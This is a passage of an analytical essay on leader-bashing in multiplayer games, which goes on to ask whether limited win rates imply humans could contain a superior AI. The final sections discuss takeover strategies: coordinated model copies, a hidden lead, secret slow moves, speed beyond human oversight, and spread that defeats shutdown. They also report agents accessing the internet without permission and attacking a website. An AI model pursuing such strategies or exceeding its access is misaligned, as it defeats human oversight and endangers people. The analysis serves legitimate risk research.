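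Contracts also solved the problem. When two programs could sign binding agreements and the third couldn't, the pair shut it out. Alliances formed even when programs could break a contract and take a penalty, though the programs gave fewer chips than under binding contracts. They learned to use these weaker contracts only because the researchers often forced them to offer one during training. Otherwise, they would have learned early on that signing led to penalties and stopped signing.

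Diplomacy's rules include no binding contracts and no penalties for breaking agreements, so players have to rely on personal trust and the threat of retaliation. These programs weren't designed to use either, so the experiments are weak evidence of how often people fail to ally. But they do show that a shared interest in stopping someone isn't enough to produce an alliance.

A coalition's strength also depends on how closely its members can coordinate. *Synchronous vs. asynchronous coalitions in multiplayer games, with applications to guts poker* (Buck, Babyak and colleagues, 2024) compares coalitions with full and partial communication when everyone else is allied against one player. In the game Matching, if two allies can secretly agree on the same random number before each round, the third player is the odd one out half the time and gets only a sixth of the prize on average. If the allies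 can agree on a general plan but must pick their numbers separately, the third player can still get a third, the same as with no coalition. Diplomacy with private messages allows the closer kind of coordination, because allies can agree on exact orders every turn.

### What a draw is worth

The benefit of stopping a leader depends mainly on how much players value a draw. In *Objectives Other Than Winning* (1974), Calhamer warned that if a draw is worth too much, three or four players may plan for one from the start and eliminate the others, while if it is worth too little, players have less reason to unite against the leader. He considered both results anti-competitive.

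Calhamer defended equal shares in a draw partly because they give the smallest power a reason to keep fighting. If small powers give up, their collapse may let the leader win.

He objected to giving players credit for finishing second in a game that someone else wins. A leader who wants to avoid a draw can still help a rival finish a good second. He describes a postal game in which the last three players had 17, 11 and 6 centres. The player with 11 could have secured second place by handing the leader one centre, but cared only about wins and draws. The player with 6 would have liked to finish second, but any attack on the player with 11 would have let the leader win at once. So the two joined forces and got a three-way draw.

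Calhamer thought players in this position almost always unite too late. They have been fighting each other all game, their units are often in the wrong places, and they have to give up goals that were nearly within reach.

Equal shares also give the defenders a reason to eliminate a player so that fewer share the draw. Cutting a four-way draw to three raises each remaining share from 25% to 33%, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of still stopping the leader is above 75%. For cutting a five-way draw to four, the threshold is 80%. In *How often do games draw?*, RoganJosh explains the four-way case by counting the guesses the leader must get right to win, each at even odds. If the leader needs one, the others shouldn't try to cut the draw. If the leader needs two, trying makes no difference on average, and if the leader needs three or more, they should try.

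### Staying out of first place

McLachlin calls what happened to his Russia "early leader syndrome". He advises players to let at least one other power be as strong as they are, or slightly stronger, through the middle of the game, unless they are close enough to victory to rush for it or the others are unlikely to unite.

McLachlin did better in another game, playing England. Germany attacked him in 1903, but Austria then attacked Germany because it was on course for ten centres. In 1906 Turkey turned on Austria and reached 11 centres, four more than anyone else. Most players switched to containing Turkey and urged England to join them. McLachlin pretended to agree, then attacked Germany while it was busy in the east. He worked with Turkey from 1910 to 1914, turned on it in 1915 and won. Germany and Turkey had each drawn a coalition, while England recovered with less attention from the others.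 McLachlin chose these games to make his point, so they illustrate the method but don't establish how often it works.

RoganJosh likewise suggests in *How often do games draw?* that a leader stopped by a coalition may have made a tactical mistake by taking a clear lead too soon.

James recommends hiding ambition as well as strength. A player who mentions solo chances becomes a target, unless it is to warn about somebody else's. Experienced players may also want to pose as casual ones, though they can lose allies who would have preferred an expert.

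But James doesn't think players should weaken themselves to calm their rivals. Rivals sometimes ask a leader not to build a unit the leader has earned, and James advises refusing. Rivals are more likely to attack someone who has just given up a unit, and time is short. A typical solo takes 10 to 12 game-years, so a player starting with three centres has to gain more than one a year. Staying second therefore means growing about as fast as the strongest rival, so a good player still looks fairly dangerous.

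### Capturing the hardest centre early

Since most solos need a centre across the main stalemate line, James advises taking one well before it's needed. Opponents start thinking seriously about how to stop a player who has ten or more centres, and by the time that player has 16, they have probably blocked the way across.

The location of a player's centres therefore matters more than their number. James thinks France may have a better chance with ten centres including Tunis than with twelve on its own side of the line, and that Germany may be better off with ten including Warsaw than with twelve without it. The smaller position also attracts less attention. PlayDiplomacy's *Lecture #16* likewise criticises leaders who run up to a stalemate line and stall there, and says they should have changed their plans earlier.

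### Keeping weak rivals alive

James also warns against eliminating players too quickly, because two or three survivors can coordinate more easily. A larger group quarrels more, reacts more slowly and is more likely to include someone who will help the leader.

Suppose Russia is overrunning Germany and invites France to take a share. James suggests that France consider refusing, even though the German centres would be easy to take and France will need some of them eventually. A surviving Germany would keep Russia busy and might be grateful, and France could use its units to finish off England or take Tunis. If Germany collapses, Russia gains most of the German centres, and the southern powers are more likely to ally with Russia than to attack it.

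James supports this with about 130 solos in webDiplomacy games with messages, played from 2019 to 2021. Nearly 80% ended with at least four players alive, and nearly half with at least five. This is weak evidence by itself because James doesn't compare these games with ones that leaders failed to win. Draws in the large webDiplomacy dataset included about 4.5 players on average, so many players often survive whether or not anyone wins. Nelson's email games are better evidence, since only about a quarter of those that came down to three players ended in a solo, compared with 40% overall.

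### Splitting the coalition

To win, a leader needs only one defender to change sides or stop trying. Calhamer saw that a leader can win over a player who values second place by offering it, and gives up little by doing so. The offer worked especially well under webDiplomacy's old points-per-centre scoring. One contributor to the site's thread on draws recalled that a leader with 14 or 15 centres could easily win if the second player had ten or more.

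When second place is worth nothing, the leader can instead use the threat of whittling, which means eliminating small powers so that fewer players share the draw. Birsan's *Whittling the Draw Size and the Win Only School* gives the example of a board with 15, 10, 3, 3, 2 and 1 centres. The leader encourages the player with ten to cut the small powers out of the draw, then warns the small powers, truthfully, that their ally wants to eliminate them. The small powers had expected to share in the draw, but now they have little to gain from defending the line, and some would rather see the leader win than be eliminated before the others draw. Birsan advises the leader to talk about "beating" the traitor instead of winning, and to avoid calling anyone weak.

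James describes how weak players with no hope of a draw sometimes offer to serve a stronger neighbour as a client state. They provide units and information, and want only the satisfaction of helping someone win. Leaders tend to distrust these offers, although James finds them more sincere than most recipients believe. A client with three or four centres can help significantly, but one with only one or two is often too weak.

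Threatening to throw the game to someone else is a less reliable method. A player under attack warns the others that if they continue, a third player will get enough centres to win. Calhamer would have liked a winning total of 12 or 16 centres, but he thought such threats could too easily disrupt a game with a lower target. James says they usually fail, because a player with only a couple of centres left rarely has much control over who captures them. A threat should work better from someone who still holds a centre that the leader needs, since the others can't keep attacking without risking a win for the leader.

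A leader stopped at a stalemate line can also retreat and hope that its rivals turn on each other. According to the thread on draws, a webDiplomacy player called anlari tried this as Turkey after the others stopped Turkey's advance in 1909. Turkey later pulled its units so far back that the others could have attacked each other or taken Turkish centres with much less risk, but they did neither. They would have needed Russia's help to eliminate Germany, and Russia's player refused on principle to eliminate anyone just to reduce the number of players sharing the draw. The stalemate lasted until the moderators made anlari accept a five-way draw.

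## How reliably rivals combine against a leader in recorded play

Rivals sometimes combine against a leader and can hold one back for years, but nobody seems to have counted how often they do it when they have the chance. Most of the evidence is indirect and has more than one explanation. It fits best with players reacting, often late, to a lead they can see and overlooking a stronger player who isn't ahead yet.

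A direct count would take positions in which one player is ahead and compare how often the others attack that player with how often they attack each other. But leaders would attract some extra attacks simply because they have longer borders and more to take.

### Diplomacy with and without messages

Solos are rarer in Burton's collection when players can talk, which fits leader-bashing. The rates for individual powers fit it even better.

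| Power | Solo rate, no press | Solo rate, full press |
|---|---|---|
| France | 13.0% | 7.7% |
| Turkey | 10.1% | 6.8% |
| Germany | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| England | 7.3% | 6.8% |
| Russia | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| Austria | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Italy | 5.6% | 4.6% |

France, Turkey and Germany win most often in games without messages, and they account for nearly all of the difference between the columns. The other four powers together win about as often with messages as without. Players who can talk may be agreeing to contain the powers with the best positions.

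But some powers may need messages more than others. Russia has home centres on both sides of the main stalemate line, so it may have more to gain from making deals. No-press games also last longer, with a median of 14 game-years compared with 11 for full-press games. That gives a leader more time to reach 18 centres, and players who can't talk may take longer to settle for a draw.

The two kinds of game also attract different players, who may quit at different rates. On webDiplomacy, the gap under draw-size scoring is about two percentage points overall but about 12 in high-stakes games, so talking may mainly help players who know how to use it against a leader.

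### When three players are left

Nelson's estimate that about 75% of three-player endgames are drawn came out of an argument between two other players. Douglas Van Belle had said that three-player endgames are almost always drawn, and that most wins come when five or more players are still on the board a few moves before the end. He thought this matched theories of "anarchic systems", in which no authority governs the competitors. Dan Shoham replied that most wins pass through a stage with only three players, so draws can't be that common in three-player endgames.

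Both seem to have overstated their case. The table shows how many players were still alive at the end of the 105 wins in Nelson's database.

| Players alive at the end | Wins |
|---|---|
| Six | 6 |
| Five | 17 |
| Four | 40 |
| Three | 37 |
| Two | 5 |

Only 40% of the wins ended with three or fewer players alive, so Shoham was wrong about most wins. Five or more players were alive at the end of 22%. Van Belle could still be right about the position a few moves earlier, but only if a player was often eliminated in those last moves.

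Shoham also checked ten of his own wins. Only two still had five or more players alive within a year of victory. Not counting powers with only one or two centres, none had five or more players in the last two years. Nelson points out that this may reflect how Shoham plays more than Diplomacy in general.

If concessions count as wins, the database implies that 28% of games that ended with three or fewer players were solos, compared with 57% of those that ended with four or more. We'd expect this difference if two rivals can coordinate against a leader more easily than three or four can.

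There are at least two other explanations. Players who expect a draw have a reason to eliminate weak survivors first, so games already heading for a draw tend to shrink to three players. A three-way draw also doesn't always involve a leader. Three players with 12, 11 and 11 centres may agree to stop without any ganging up.

### Powers on the far side of the board

Burton also calculated how often each power solos in games where a particular rival survives. A power solos much less often when a rival on its own side of the main stalemate line survives, and more often when a distant one does.

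| Power | Solo rate, all games | If a nearby rival survives | If a distant rival survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 8.0% | 3.3% (England) | 12.6% (Turkey) |
| France | 10.3% | 3.2% (England) | 15.4% (Turkey) |
| Turkey | 8.3% | 1.9% (Austria) | 13.3% (England) |
| Austria | 5.9% | 1.1% (Turkey) | 9.5% (England) |

Burton considers the German figures strong evidence of the spoiler effect, because Germany and Turkey share some neighbours and a surviving Turkey keeps those neighbours busy. On this reading, the table shows players failing to combine, since they keep fighting a local war while somebody else wins.

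Turkey's survival may also be a result of who won instead of a reason for it. A rise from 8.0% to 12.6% means that Turkey survives about 1.6 times as often in games that Germany wins as in all games. We'd expect that even without a spoiler effect, because Germany rarely needs the Turkish centres. An Austrian winner usually does, and Austria almost never solos while Turkey is alive.

The table only uses survival at the end of the game. To separate the explanations, we'd need to know who was alive and fighting in the middle, before anyone was close to winning.

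### A Turkey stopped at 16 centres

The best account of a coalition that worked is in *How often do games draw?*, where several players discuss a webDiplomacy game they played together. In that game, anlari, playing Turkey, later retreated in the hope that the others would fight each other.

According to jasnah, one of the opponents, Turkey reached 16 centres "with little resistance". Some players apparently found Turkey's threat to win useful. Four opponents closed the stalemate line in 1909, when Turkey was two centres short of a solo, and held it until the game ended in a five-way draw. Their comments suggest that it was a no-press game, in which case they did this without exchanging messages.

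The players who defended so well had therefore failed to act while Turkey was growing. They were also close to falling out. Germany's player, teccles, was fairly sure the others were about to eliminate Germany, and thought many people in that position would have thrown the game to Turkey instead of hoping for the best.

It's hard to tell how much of the defence was teamwork, because the map has a strong defensive line at that point, and a player who guards their own border may complete the line without thinking about the others.

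The coalition stayed together even after Turkey pulled back. RoganJosh argued that none of the defenders had a realistic chance of a solo, so they had little reason to risk giving Turkey a second chance at one. On that view, they kept defending the line out of self-interest rather than loyalty to each other.

This game is weak evidence of how often coalitions succeed, because jasnah brought it up as the most extreme case of a retreating leader they had ever seen. Another contributor, VillageIdiot, thought that stopping a leader isn't very hard once everybody has decided to do it, but that comment doesn't cover how often everybody decides to.

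### Robbing and refusing to trade in Catan

In Catan, leader-bashing should show up in where players put the robber and whom they refuse to trade with. There seem to be no published counts of whom players target with the robber in games between people.

Such counts would need a sensible baseline. A player choosing at random among three opponents would rob the strongest a third of the time. The real baseline is higher, because a leader usually has more cards to steal and buildings beside more tiles. Players might therefore rob the leader half the time just by looking for the best target.

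Félix (2023), in *An analysis of: Settlers of Catan*, examined a log of 50 four-player games. Players who gained more cards also lost more. This could be because opponents robbed whoever was doing well, or because the losses include cards traded away and cards discarded after someone rolled a 7, both of which tend to rise with the number of cards a player has. The log records losses to the robber separately, but not who was ahead at the time.

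One player took part in all 50 games and won half of them (95% interval 37% to 63%), twice the equal share of 25%. Whatever the opponents did to stop this player, it didn't bring the win rate close to that share. However, the log's owner may have chosen which games to include, and we don't know how good the opponents were.

Conversations between players offer better evidence that people try to isolate a leader. In *Trading in a multiplayer board game*, Guhe and Lascarides (2012) collected 21 games in which people had to negotiate trades by typing. In one, a player warned the others not to give an opponent wheat because the wheat would let him win. The researchers didn't count how often players gave such warnings.

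It can also be hard to tell why somebody refuses a trade. In another game, a player with two clay cards told someone offering wheat that they had no clay. In a third, a player admitted to having clay but wanted to keep it. Because the software recorded everyone's cards, Guhe and Lascarides could separate players who couldn't make a trade from those who wouldn't. The same method would show whether people refuse the leader more often than others, although a player may also refuse because they need the card.

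A later study, *Game strategies for The Settlers of Catan* (Guhe and Lascarides, 2014), used 38 games between people to compare human players with computer programs, but only on what the players built. It left robbing and negotiation for future work.

The possible effect of trade refusals is clearer than their frequency. *The effectiveness of persuasion in The Settlers of Catan* (Guhe and Lascarides, 2014) reports simulations in which one program played three others and could tell two of them to stop trading with the third. Those two always obeyed, so the simulations tested a perfectly reliable embargo. Each version played 10,000 games.

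A permanent embargo helped the program most when it began early. Starting when a leader had seven points was almost as good as starting at three, but eight was too late, because the leader could usually win without trading. The standard JSettlers program's rule against trading with anyone who has eight or more points is a simple form of leader-bashing, but it starts too late to do much good.

Embargoes that lasted one round did very little. The program needed at least two to gain anything, and with two it won 26.1% of games instead of 25%. Programs that waited for a leader to reach eight points made no significant gain even when they could order eight embargoes, because the game usually ended after they had used one or two.

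These figures understate the harm to the leader, because the other three players share whatever the leader loses. In earlier simulations by the same researchers, a program that never traded won 12.7% of its games, about half an equal 25% share. A complete trade boycott from the start would therefore be very damaging, but opponents rarely have an obvious reason to begin one that early.

Even a program that could both order embargoes and force opponents to accept its trades won only a little over 38% of its games. Guhe and Lascarides say this is because the game involves a lot of chance and players can always trade with the bank or a port.

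### Sabotage in contests

In contests for jobs, prizes and sports titles, competitors may hurt a rival's result instead of improving their own. Economists have studied this behavior, which they call sabotage. It resembles leader-bashing, but saboteurs usually act alone.

*Strategic Behavior in Contests with Ability Heterogeneous Agents* (Riedl, Grad and Lettl, 2019) is the largest study here, using 38 million ratings by about 75,000 people in 511 weekly design contests over ten years. Members of an online community submitted designs and rated each other's work, and the organisers picked a winner from the highest-rated entries. Competitors could therefore hurt a rival by giving a good design a low rating.

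To detect sabotage, Riedl and colleagues compared people's ratings of designs in weeks when those people had entered the contest with their ratings in weeks when they hadn't. Sabotage was uncommon, and the most able designers were both the main saboteurs and the main targets. Strategic ratings of all kinds, including people's high ratings of their own work, may have changed the winner in 12% of contests and 25% of close ones.

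The strongest competitors were targeted, but mostly by each other. Weak players mostly preferred to promote themselves, whereas in ordinary leader-bashing we'd expect them to join in, since they also gain when the leader falls.

Some of the low ratings may also have been sincere, since people who have just worked on a design may judge rival ideas more harshly without meaning to hurt anyone. But doubling the gap between prizes raised the probability of sabotage by 2.2 percentage points, which is some evidence that at least some of the low ratings were deliberate.

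Giving a low rating requires almost no sacrifice, whereas containing a leader in Diplomacy can take most of a player's units. If sabotage is uncommon even when it requires so little, we shouldn't assume that rivals will reliably make large sacrifices to stop a leader.

According to Riedl and colleagues, earlier studies mostly agree that more able competitors are more likely to be sabotaged, but disagree about who attacks them. Several found that weaker competitors do most of the sabotage. One of these, *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter, 2012), used a 2009 rule change at the judo world championships as a natural experiment. Judo provides little evidence about coalitions, though, because each competitor faces one opponent at a time and can't choose whom to target.

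### Keeping strong players in

The quiz show *The Weakest Link* looks like a good test of whether people remove strong rivals. Contestants answer questions to build a shared prize and vote one player out after each round. The last two then compete for the whole amount. A strong player is useful early, when correct answers add to the prize, but becomes a threat as the final approaches.

In the first French series, contestants voted against the weakest player, which is the opposite of ganging up on the leader. The early votes are weak evidence, though, because everyone then benefited from keeping strong players in the team. Contestants also failed to use all the information they had about each other.

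The vote among the last three contestants is a better test, because whoever survives it must beat the other survivor. Yuan found that these votes matched game theory when there was only one possible way to break a tie, but much less well when the tie-break was uncertain. Even the match is weak evidence, since reasonable assumptions could produce an equilibrium for every outcome that occurred.

Contestants may also vote for reasons unrelated to ability. Psychologists found that people were less likely to vote out the person standing beside them than someone further away, according to the University of Lincoln's *Love thy neighbour* (2012). *Tit-for-Tat voting by contestants in the TV quiz-show 'The Weakest Link'*, by Goddard, Hylton and colleagues, looked at another possible motive, voting against someone because they voted against you. So if a strong player is voted out early, we can't assume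 that the others saw them as a threat.

People also sometimes side with the stronger party in a dispute. *Modeling Human Behavior in a Strategic Network Game with Complex Group Dynamics* (2025) describes a game in which people and computer programs compete for popularity and can attack each other. When two people began fighting, the other people and all the programs took the side of the one with better connections. This was a single incident among experienced players, but it suggests that joining a strong player can be safer than opposing one.

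### Strength that doesn't show as a lead

Rivals can only react to strength they notice. Gürtler, Münster and Nieken (2013), in *Information Policy in Tournaments with Sabotage*, argue that workers who lead a contest attract more sabotage because they are more dangerous rivals, so workers may hold back early on to avoid it. They propose that organisers conceal the interim results so that nobody knows whom to sabotage. They support this with a mathematical model and an experiment.

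That fits Diplomacy players' advice about staying out of first place. It also implies that a better player can do well for a long time if the score doesn't show their advantage.

Rivals can misjudge even a visible position if they look only at the score. In Colonist's *Improve bot robber placement*, users complained in 2020 that the site's Catan programs identified the leader only by points. One described an opponent who collected eight ore whenever somebody rolled a 4, while the programs kept putting the robber on a tile that gave the same player one card. These are anecdotes about programs, but people who count only points would make the same mistake.

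Two recent experiments with language models come closer to testing hidden strength. In *Agent Island* (Murphy 2026), seven models at a time played a game based on the television show *Survivor*. In each of five rounds, the players talked in private, made speeches to the group and voted one player out. The five eliminated players then chose the winner from the last two. Players had anonymous names, and no score or territory showed who was ahead.

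The strongest model, GPT-5.5, won 68 of its 152 games, or 45% (95% interval 37% to 53%), about three times the equal share. The other players could have removed it in any of five votes, and a majority could have done so without risk, losing only a possible ally. Evidently they didn't reliably vote it out.

The simplest explanation is that the others couldn't tell which player was strongest. But GPT-5.5 may also have been good at turning attention to other players, which is a large part of skill in this game. It probably also had some help from related models, since OpenAI's models were 15.7 percentage points more likely than other companies' models to support an OpenAI finalist in the final vote. Murphy's logs include the reason for every vote, so researchers could check how often players voted against GPT-5.5 because they thought it was dangerous.

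People did about as well in a war game with four players. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the board game Risk so that players could see only their own territories and those next to them. Each player had a secret goal of conquering two particular regions. Forty people played 82 games, each against three language models, and won 41.5% of them. Language models of mixed ability won 22% from the same starting positions.

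A person about to win might have looked harmless to an opponent on the other side of the map. But the models were also very agreeable. They closed a deal in 94% of their negotiations and promised to send troops to help an opponent about six times as often per deal as people did. They may have been too willing to help to stop people from winning, and might have failed even if they could see the whole map. O'Neill and colleagues don't report how often players attacked whoever was ahead, so we can't tell these explanations apart.

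In one experiment, barring a model from all negotiations cut its win rate from 22.2% to 12.3%, while letting it negotiate with only one opponent cut the rate to 16.7%. Opponents who recognised a stronger player early could therefore greatly reduce its chance of winning just by refusing to talk to it.

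## What limited win rates imply for a superior AI facing many humans

The modest win rates of good players are only weak evidence that people could hold back a much more capable AI. Most of the records come from players who were somewhat better than their opponents, held one seat each and had a lead everyone could see. An AI might differ in all three ways, though people would also have options that players in a game lack.

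The argument from games to AI needs four premises:

1. The best players of free-for-all games win only a limited share of them.
2. The limit comes from how rivals respond, and not from luck or the rules.
3. The limit persists as the skill gap grows.
4. A superior AI among many humans would face the same conditions.

If all four are true, such an AI would probably fail to gain decisive control, meaning enough power that nobody could stop it or take the power back.

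A brief search did not find this argument published in this form, so this version is a reconstruction, though several authors defend or dispute parts of it.

### Related arguments about AI

Katja Grace's 2022 essay for AI Impacts comes closest to the conclusion, though it doesn't draw on multiplayer games. As evidence that the smarter party often fails to gain control, Grace notes that elephants don't rule gnats, and that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. She also argues that humans are powerful mainly because they share knowledge and coordinate, so we shouldn't expect something a little smarter than one person to outdo a whole society. Even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years.

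Unlike the argument from games, this would apply even if nobody opposed the AI. The essay's comparison with corporations is closer to premise 2. Corporations pursue goals that differ from the public's, can do far more than any individual and seek power, yet other organised groups more or less keep them under control. AI Impacts acknowledges the reply that corporations are easier to control because they consist of people. The essay ends by calling existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but not overwhelmingly likely.

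The closest parallel to leader-bashing is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a theory about how states deter one another. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, its rivals will sabotage the project through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres, and that the leading AI powers are already in this position. If this is right, rivals will attack a leader because it is ahead, as premise 2 requires. But the theory is about states stopping one another's projects, which they can watch from outside, so it doesn't show that people could stop an AI that was already acting for itself.

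Other authors doubt that rivalry protects anyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an arms race between states could cause humanity to lose control of AI. On this view, the states are too busy competing with each other to deal with the AI, like distant powers in Diplomacy that keep fighting a local war while another player wins. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that AIs and humans could reach a mutually beneficial agreement only if neither side was much stronger, and that large imbalances of power between human groups have usually gone badly for the weaker group.

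*Just for fun*, a forum post, proposes using a game like Diplomacy to make the opposite case, by illustrating how an AI takeover might work. The game would be played online by at least seven or so players, with simultaneous turns and territory to control. The same kind of game can evidently illustrate either conclusion, so the argument has to rest on its premises.

### Premise 1: the best players win a limited share

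This premise is broadly true of the players we have records for. Strong Diplomacy players probably solo in 10% to 25% of their competitive games, and the best Catan programs have won about half their games against three weaker ones.

The main objection is that many of these players weren't trying to win outright. A draw was often good enough, as when the eventual 2019 online champion turned down a solo win. An AI that wanted control and saw little value in sharing it would take more risks and also lose more often, so we can't count all the draws as wins. Without results from games that reward only solo wins, we don't know how high its win rate would go, but it would probably stay well below 100% against competent opponents.

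### Premise 2: the limit comes from rivals

A small skill gap can explain much of the low solo rate in Diplomacy, though luck can't. The programs scored around 25% against humans, which is what the Ghost-Rating formula predicts for a player twice as good as each opponent, even if the opponents don't form a coalition. A system with a larger advantage might have scored more.

The threefold difference in solo rates between webDiplomacy's two scoring systems suggests that the rules also matter a great deal. The scoring seems to have worked through the rivals, by changing how much they gained from stopping a leader, so part of the premise still holds. But the limit on win rates then depends on incentives that may be quite different outside the game.

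Rivals clearly stop some leaders, but nobody seems to have measured how often they do so when they have the chance. The premise is therefore plausible for some games but unproven as a general explanation.

### Premise 3: the limit persists as the skill gap grows

Evidence from games supports this premise the least. DipNet's rate of solo victories rose from 28.9% to 100% as its opponents got weaker.

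The best reply is that people can cooperate, which the weakest opponents couldn't. Diplomacy's map also limits even a perfect player, who can't break a completed stalemate line. Six ordinary players could therefore stop a perfect one if they got their units into place in time and kept repeating the right orders.

But skill matters a lot before the line is complete. A stronger player can take a centre on the far side early, avoid looking dangerous, or persuade one defender to leave. The ceiling therefore applies only once the line is complete, and a better player should end up in that position less often.

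AI Impacts uses "headroom" to mean how far anyone could improve on human performance at a task. Noughts and crosses has none, because people can already play it perfectly, but there is probably plenty in contests where the result depends on being better than the opponent. Holding a finished stalemate line is like noughts and crosses, but everything that leads up to it is a contest and so probably has much more headroom.

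For premise 3 to carry over to AI, people would need a defence that, like the stalemate line, holds however clever the attacker is. Current security doesn't seem to provide one. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, reports that in the summer of 2026 internal OpenAI agents accessed the internet without permission and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. We can't judge from one incident how well better defences would work, but the agents that got through were much less capable than the AI in this argument.

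The gap in ability between AI and humans also has no fixed size. According to AI Impacts, AI systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems equal to a million human civilisations probably could. A limit that holds for the weaker systems may not hold for stronger ones, and developers are likely to keep building more capable systems.

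People will also have better tools by then, including AI that doesn't pursue goals of its own. The relevant gap is therefore between the AI and people using these tools, which could be much smaller than the gap between the AI and unaided people. This is a good reason to think the gap may stay modest for some time, but not that a large gap would be harmless.

### Premise 4: what an AI could do that a player can't

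A Diplomacy player controls one power out of seven, but many copies of a single AI model can run at once. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents, all running the same Anthropic model, that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. If every agent worked the whole time, together they put in about 14 years of 40-hour weeks.

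We can get a rough idea of what extra seats are worth by extending the Ghost-Rating formula. If one side holds *k* of the seven seats and each of its players is *r* times as good as each opponent, its expected share of the points is

rk / (rk + 7 − k)

| Seats held | Equal to each opponent | Twice as good as each opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 25% |
| 2 | 29% | 44% |
| 3 | 43% | 60% |
| 4 | 57% | 73% |

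A second seat raises a player's chance of winning slightly more than doubling their rating would. The formula also leaves out the advantage of having allies who never betray each other, which would be very large in Diplomacy.

But copies of a model don't automatically act as one player. When six copies of SearchBot played at the same table, each played for itself. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures and sabotage, as well as collusion, in experiments with groups of agents. Agents could work together efficiently when they treated one another as tools, with clear requests and results, but they did worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and nobody in charge.

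The team that proved Fermat's Last Theorem avoided much of this problem. It had one lead agent, 999 helpers, a shared database and a list of 60 statements to prove. The earlier version of the project took a researcher and dozens of agents 11 days, and its first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the work. A secret bid for power would be harder to organise, since the agents would have to build their own infrastructure while avoiding detection. Still, Martin describes a team that organised most of its own work once people had provided the tools.

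Copies of an AI can leave people with very little even if the copies don't cooperate. Each copy of Cicero won only about 20% of the time against humans who knew they were facing it, but together the copies won 20 of the 24 games. If many AI systems compete for power, people need to know the chance that any of them succeeds, and they can't work that out from the success rate of the best one.

Different AI systems might also ally with one another or with people. The forum post *a common sense argument for mutually misaligned agis* discusses the idea that AIs whose goals conflict with ours probably conflict with each other too, so people could play them off against one another. A commenter predicts that AIs which partly share human goals would form a coalition around humanity, and that the others might then form an opposing coalition. Which alliances form depends heavily on who can make believable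 promises. In Hughes and colleagues' experiments, two programs that could sign binding contracts shut out a third that couldn't. If AIs could verify each other's intentions but not ours, people could be shut out in the same way. But a single AI that sided with people could expose what the rest were planning.

A popular AI also talks to far more people than any player does. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has 1.2 billion weekly users according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), or roughly one person in seven worldwide. An AI that advised the members of a coalition would have opportunities to divide it that no Diplomacy player has. But the number of users shows how many people an AI can reach, not how many it can control, because users can ignore its advice or compare it with another system's. Cicero was also only about half as successful as humans at persuading other humans.

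An AI that acts faster than humans would also remove a protection that Diplomacy gives its players. Everyone in the game gets the same time to negotiate and one set of orders per turn, so slow thinkers never miss a move. Even so, rivals often take game years to unite. Anthropic points out that existing institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. If an AI could act in hours, a coalition that took weeks to form might be too late to stop it.

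An AI could also hide its lead. Most evidence of leader-bashing involves leads that everyone could see. In *Agent Island*, where no score showed who was strongest, GPT-5.5 won 45% of its games at tables of seven. The forum post *more thoughts on the human agi war* accepts an earlier argument that a hostile AI would make slow, secret moves that never set off a general alarm, and that people would struggle to form a united force.

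The greatest difference may be that an AI could gain new kinds of strength. A Diplomacy player can't invent a better army, but an AI might develop new technology or take over computers. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that swarms of agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. That is only one person's forecast. If an AI did double its resources unnoticed, though, it would face a coalition prepared for a much weaker opponent.

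### Premise 4: what people could do that players can't

In a contest with AI, people would start with nearly all the resources, whereas Diplomacy powers start almost level. The games therefore show how much skill helps when resources are equal, but not whether it can overcome a large deficit. AI Impacts points out that AI systems might have no property, vote or wages, and that the income from their work might go to their owners. An AI in that position would have to steal what it needed or persuade people to hand it over.

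People can also change the rules. Diplomacy players can't limit how many units an expert builds or lock an expert in a room, but AI developers routinely impose similar limits. The 1,000 agents in Martin's account had no internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions. Along with his warning, Amodei proposed a three-part plan to slow down AI development, and Anthropic committed to the first part without waiting for its competitors, according to Franzen.

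*more thoughts on the human agi war* argues that people can make several moves before a dangerous AI exists to respond, and that they are wasting the opportunity. In Diplomacy, this would be like six players arranging their units for years before the seventh arrived. They could complete a stalemate line in advance if they knew where it was and agreed to build it.

The simplest way to stop the system is to switch it off. While a model runs only on its developer's computers, a single volunteer can do this without a coalition. If copies have spread to machines in many countries, several parties have to act together, and that is far harder to arrange. As in the volunteer's dilemma, the result also depends on how much each party would lose and gain by acting.

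The ratio would be small if everyone believed that the alternative was losing control permanently. It could be large if they doubted the danger, depended on the system for their income, or expected a competitor to use the pause to overtake them. Governments that see AI as a race worry about being overtaken, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes how this fear can itself be destabilising. Being able to act early therefore helps people only if they also recognise the threat early.

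People may also have less reason to act against a leading AI than Diplomacy players have to act against a leading player. A solo win in Diplomacy is a loss for everyone else, so every rival would prefer to prevent it. But a capable AI can be useful to its owners and users until it becomes dangerous, which gives them reasons to protect it. An AI may also have little reason to seize control, which would work in people's favour. AI Impacts argues that taking over would be so difficult and take so many resources that it may not be worthwhile for most goals.

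Premise 4 is therefore false as it stands, but the differences don't all favour the AI. People's advantages are greatest while a system is confined, easy to identify and short of resources. Most of these advantages shrink as it gains copies, users and money. The comparison with games works best for an AI that is somewhat better than people and makes its attempt early and in the open. The conclusion is reasonable for that AI, but the comparison is weakest for the much more capable AI that people usually worry about.

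None of this shows that such an AI would succeed. If the argument from games is wrong, we only lose one reason to expect the AI to fail.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose the limit did carry over, and an AI had the same chance of gaining control as SearchBot had of a solo, 13.8% per attempt. That sounds reassuring for a single attempt. Over five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

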